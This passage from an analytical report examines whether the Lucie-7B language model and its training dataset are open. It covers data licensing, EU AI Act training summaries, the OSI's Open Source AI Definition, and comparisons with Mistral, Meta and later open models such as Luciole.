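GENCI, the public agency that provides France's research supercomputers, made a stronger claim in November 2025. It said that "only documents with open access or under open license" went into the dataset, apart from one sub-corpus that the team described but did not redistribute. This is false for most of the corpus if "open access" includes permission to reuse the work, as it often does among researchers. It may be true if the term only means that anyone can read the page without paying, but the same could be said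 of most text in Common Crawl. GENCI also mentions the filter for copyright opt-outs, which LINAGORA would have had little need for if all the web pages had been openly licensed.

GENCI also says that the datasets carry a Creative Commons licence, without naming which one. Some of these licences forbid commercial use. LINAGORA can license only the rights it holds, such as those in its own selection and annotations, and not the rights in blog posts written by others. The terms of Claire and Stac rule out commercial use of those subsets, whatever licence the whole dataset carries. These subsets make up less than 0.1% of the tokens, and a company could leave them out by filtering on the source field, so they are a much smaller obstacle to commercial use than the web text.

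Hunter's condition, which also appears on OpenLLM France's code page, is that the training data be openly licensed. Lucie doesn't meet it, because a large majority of the text has no open licence from its authors. Lucie nearly meets Maudet's looser version, since 99.75% of the raw corpus for the main phase is public. Lorré's wording would allow the omission of Persée.

### Complaints and removals

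No takedown request, lawsuit or legal audit concerning the Lucie Training Dataset appears to be public. In August 2026 the dataset was still on Hugging Face, where OpenLLM France's page showed about 4,100 recent downloads. This is mildly reassuring, but rights holders may not have checked the dataset. A publisher would have to search billions of records to find its own articles, and Lucie is a small target for legal action compared with ChatGPT.

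Other open projects have been taken down. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it in 2025 after complaints about the Dutch corpus it was trained on. MATH, a widely used set of competition mathematics problems, was taken off Hugging Face because of a copyright notice. LAION, a large collection of links to images, went offline after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, and its makers later released a cleaned version. Such removals come suddenly, and researchers who built on the data can no longer reproduce their own results.

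## Whether publishing the data set Lucie apart from Mistral, Meta and others

When Lucie came out in January 2025, Mistral and Meta were keeping their training data private, so they had no public data set to take down. LINAGORA's team most often compared its own model with Mistral 7B, from 2023, and Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024.

| | Lucie-7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published, with copies saved during training | Published | Published |
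| Licence on the weights | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own, with restrictions |
| Code | For preparing the data and training | For running the model | For running the model |
| Description of the pretraining data | Every subset, with token counts | None | Total size and rough proportions |
| Pretraining data | Nearly all | None | None |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell what it covers. Lucie's licence was no more open than Mistral 7B's, and both met Maudet's condition that a licence should not restrict who uses a model or for what. Lucie differed from both rivals in the last three rows of the table.

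Mistral withheld information about its training data as a matter of policy. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The same page says Mistral also keeps its training logic proprietary. The Lucie team therefore could not give even the size of Mistral 7B's training set when comparing the two models. Meta disclosed more about Llama, but Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* notes that the company routinely declined to say which sources its engineers had chosen.

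### Mistral's and Meta's later models

Mistral released its Mistral 3 family in December 2025, again under Apache 2.0. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* refers to "open-sourcing our models" and also calls the largest of them, Mistral Large 3, an "open weight" model. "Open weight" is the accurate term. The European Open Source AI Index's current entry on the model records no information about the pretraining or fine-tuning data and no training code.

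Mistral Large 4 followed in October 2026, with 1.05 trillion parameters and a tighter licence. According to Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the licence restricts companies that want to resell the model as a hosted service. Goodtech may favour LINAGORA, since its site menu advertises LINAGORA's products. The article also implies that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires a fully public training set, but that requirement comes from LINAGORA.

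Meta has moved the other way on licensing. It released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) called it "open source!" But Meta made Glimmer by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, and Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that the larger model, Muse Spark, is proprietary. To know what shaped Glimmer, an outsider would therefore need more than a complete archive of the ordinary text used for it. They would also need to know what Muse Spark contributed and what Meta had trained Muse Spark on.

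### What the AI Act makes them disclose

European law now requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a copyright policy and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that open-source models are not exempt from the summary. Under the template, providers must name large public datasets and their own web crawlers and, as Pinsent Masons describes, list the websites that supplied the most data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market a year earlier, including all three in the table.

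Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, one of the smaller Mistral 3 models, gives few details. The company ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. It enters "NA" for crawler names and, where the template asks for websites, describes kinds of site, such as "general-knowledge websites" and patent portals.

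That is still more than Mistral used to disclose. According to the summary, Mistral trained the model on data from users of its other services, unless they opted out, and on text generated by its own models. The user data is a good reason not to publish everything, because people wouldn't want their chatbot conversations in a public corpus. Mistral also says that its crawlers respect robots.txt, the same signal LINAGORA used. A website owner can check Lucie's data to see whether LINAGORA's filter worked, but can't check Mistral's claim the same way.

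The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. One grade is for transparency, and the other is for usefulness to people who might want to act on the information, such as rights holders. In early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had these results:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Luciole Base (Lucie's successor) | A | A+ |
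| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |

OpenAI does not release GPT-6 Astra's weights, yet its summary scores about as well as those of Mistral and Meta, so publishing weights does not seem to make a company more forthcoming about data. AIAL also lists two of Mistral's coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, as lacking a required summary. Mistral Large 4 was not on any of AIAL's lists.

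Some summaries may exist unnoticed. A week after the Mistral 3 launch, the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that it had seen no meaningful summary for those models, though Mistral's summary is dated four months before the launch. In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), the researchers say they found some companies' summaries, including Mistral's, only by accident. They also report that most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version, so nobody could tell which pages they had used.

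Even an excellent summary cannot replace the data. A newspaper might learn from it that a developer used its site, but not which articles survived filtering, and a researcher could not train a model on it. Mistral has also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments on copyright opt-outs but does not require signatories to release their training data.

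### The Open Source AI Definition

In the abstract for LINAGORA's June 2025 conference talk, Lorré claims more specifically that Lucie is one of the first language models to comply with the Open Source AI Definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published the AI definition on 28 October 2024.

To comply, a developer must release the weights, the code for processing the data and training the model, and what the Open Source Initiative (OSI) calls "data information". This is enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system" from the same or similar data. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the OSI's set of answers to common questions, divides training data into four classes. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to Lucie.

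| Class of data | What the developer must do | Nearest case in Lucie |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it | Wikipedia, Gallica |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Say where to get it | Web pages |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it | Bulk text from Persée |
| Unshareable: personal data, for example | Describe it in detail | None declared |

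Lucie-7B very probably meets this standard. For the web pages, LINAGORA did more than it had to by republishing the text, since a precise reference would have been enough. The annealing data is doubtful because the OSI asks for all the training data that a developer can legally share, and LINAGORA left readers to collect four of the annealing datasets from their original publishers. A strict reader could object to that, though it seems a minor failing if the datasets stay available.

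The OSI lets developers train on data that is not open, so Lucie can meet the OSI's definition despite its large amount of unlicensed web text. It still fails Hunter's condition that the training data carry an open licence.

The OSI has not confirmed Lucie's compliance and says it will not review individual systems. Before the definition was released, volunteers tested it on about a dozen systems. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that failed. The OSI stresses that these results "are not certifications of any kind." LINAGORA's claim is a self-assessment, though a well-informed one, since the Open Source Initiative's *Jean-Pierre Lorre* profiles Lorré as one of the volunteers who helped shape the definition.

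All five models that passed are older than Lucie. Lucie can still be called "one of the first" if that means one of the first models released after the definition existed.

### The dispute over leaving data out

LINAGORA had wanted a stricter standard. Maudet (2024) presented his three conditions on a slide as contributions to the OSI's definition. The OSI did not adopt the condition that 100% of training data be public.

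One of the OSI's reasons is that training data plays a different part from source code. Programmers change a piece of software by editing its source code, so an open-source licence has to come with the code. The OSI argues that people who modify a finished model do not necessarily go back to the training data. That is true of fine-tuning, but the argument is less convincing for someone who wants to change the balance of languages, which, as Hunter points out, a developer settles before fine-tuning begins.

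The legal reasons are stronger. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to publish them. Copyright creates similar obstacles, as LINAGORA found with Persée and Project Gutenberg. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* calls distributing large datasets across borders "an endless nightmare". The OSI believes that requiring full publication would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche while closed companies trained on whatever they liked.

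Critics thought the OSI had given up too much. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called the lack of an open data requirement a gap that someone would eventually have to fill. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the definition but described its rules on sharing data as contentious. Meta, whose Llama did not meet the definition, rejected it at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024), presumably because it found the definition too strict.

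Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, defended the compromise in the announcement by the Open Source Initiative (2024). She warned against a "gold standard" that no model builder would meet. Whether her warning is fair depends on what the standard requires. Several builders had already published their training data, and LINAGORA soon published nearly all of Lucie's. Publishing only data that everyone is free to reuse is much harder, and LINAGORA did not manage it with Lucie.

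The exception may not have mattered much so far. In a discussion on the OSI's forum, *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, a participant in the earlier tests observed that every system that had qualified released its training datasets. The participant asked whether anyone knew of a system that published all its code but withheld the data, and the only reply didn't address the question.

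### An independent ranking

The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists the fourteen criteria the index uses to assess models. Five cover the availability of the training code and of the data and weights for both the base model and the version people use. Six cover documentation, from code comments to a peer-reviewed paper. The last three are a packaged release, unrestricted access through a programming interface, and open licences.

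Lucie ranked tenth of the 123 models on the index in April 2026 and was still tenth in August. In April, LINAGORA's earlier model, Claire, was 65th, Llama 3.1 was 90th and Mistral Large 3 was 97th.

A model's position on the European Open Source AI Index is only a rough guide to how open its data is, because most of the criteria concern other things. Baguettotron, a small model from the French company Pleias, has AIAL's highest grades for its training summary but was 43rd on the index. The licence criterion requires open licences on "all data sources", which Lucie could not satisfy, yet Lucie's entry cites only the Apache licence on the weights. The index's first entry for Mistral Large 3 also reused old text about Mistral 7B, including a remark about code for running "our 7B model". The current entry corrects this, and its assessment of the data is unchanged.

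On the day Mistral released Mistral Large 3, the index's Andreas Liesenfeld accused the company of "open-washing", or passing off open weights as open source, and pointed out that it had recently signed an OSI letter in favour of open data (Liesenfeld, 2025). This is essentially LINAGORA's argument, but Liesenfeld has no model to promote. Outsiders need the data to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a public benchmark. But Liesenfeld goes too far in calling "true performance evaluation" impossible without documented data, since anyone can test a downloaded model on their own work.

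The alternative that Liesenfeld held up was not Lucie. It was Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative.

### Earlier and later open projects

Several earlier models also had training data that was at least partly public. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained the multilingual model BLOOM on the same French supercomputer as Lucie in 2022 and released a large part of its corpus, ROOTS. The OSI thought BLOOM would probably have passed its tests with a different licence. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, a public collection, in 2023. The American non-profit Ai2 released OLMo in 2024 with its training data, Dolma.

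Lucie's closest predecessor was CroissantLLM, a French project that trained a bilingual model on equal amounts of French and English and released both the dataset and the code about a year before Lucie. OpenLLM France calls Lucie "the first large French-focused foundation model", which is defensible if "large" excludes CroissantLLM, a model with about a fifth as many parameters. CroissantLLM's training data had a higher proportion of French.

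LINAGORA also built on these projects. CroissantAligned, which supplies most of Lucie's parallel text, comes from CroissantLLM's data. PeS2o comes from Ai2, and seven more parts of the corpus come from the Pile. If these data sets had been kept private, LINAGORA would have had to assemble much of this material itself. This is probably the best practical evidence for its argument that published data helps other developers.

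Common Corpus, which Pleias coordinated, has a stricter rule on rights than Lucie. In *Announcing Common Corpus*, Stasenko, a co-founder of Pleias, says the company's models are trained on "fully open copyright-free data". According to GENCI, the corpus has about 2 trillion tokens and records the terms of reuse for each document. GENCI also calls it the largest public database ever assembled, but Lucie's raw corpus is larger, so the claim can only be true of freely reusable text.

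Hunter had said that this kind of selection severely restricts the number of tokens, but Common Corpus is almost as big as Lucie's corpus. The selection probably reduces the amount of recent text in any one language more than it reduces the total, since much of Common Corpus, like Lucie's Gallica subsets, is digitised material with OCR errors. The Pleias 1.0 models trained on it have at most 1.2 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a model of Lucie's size could perform well if trained on such data.

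Later projects that publish their training data have built much larger models than Lucie. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and the OLMo 3 model on the index has 32 billion. Both rank above Lucie there, and YuLan-Mini, a Chinese model, ranks first. The Apertus team is still updating its models, and the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) completed an EU training summary for version 1.5 in July. LINAGORA was right that publishing its data distinguished Lucie from Mistral and Meta, but other projects had already published theirs.

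### Luciole and the reuse of Lucie's data

LINAGORA continued the practice with Luciole, which has models of 1, 8 and 23 billion parameters. Hunter described the smallest as suited to tests and small devices, the middle one to long documents, and the largest to tasks that need more reasoning. According to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base*, the team published the pretraining dataset, the code, the weights, copies of the model saved throughout training, and the training logs.

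Such records let readers catch small errors. The card's description divides the main training into phases of 3.5, 1 and 0.5 trillion tokens, while the sample counts further down give 3, 1.5 and 0.5 trillion. Both add up to 5 trillion, but the sample counts are more likely to be right because they match the number of training steps.

Luciole's training mix is much less balanced between French and English than Lucie's. The French share fell from 32.4% to 30.4%, while the English share rose from 33.2% to 41.9%. Hunter attributed this to the limited supply of French text, which made it "difficult to imagine" a very long training run with a significant proportion of French. Luciole also added Breton, Occitan, Corsican and several French creoles, which, with other regional languages, make up 0.4% of the mix, or about 20 billion tokens.

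LINAGORA has been slower to publish data from the later stages of training. On its page for Luciole 1B Instruct 1.1, OpenLLM France promises that the post-training data "will be published soon", and it makes the same promise about the technical report on the base model's card. Bpifrance's funding for the project was due to end in August 2026, so the next generation of models may depend on new funding.

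There is less evidence about whether outsiders use Lucie's data. In August 2026, OpenLLM France's page on Hugging Face showed about five times as many recent downloads for the dataset as for the base model. The dataset seems to attract more interest than the model LINAGORA trained on it, which would suit a project meant to supply other developers. But a download can be an automated test or a student opening one small subset, and the count doesn't show whether anyone trained a model or published research with the data.
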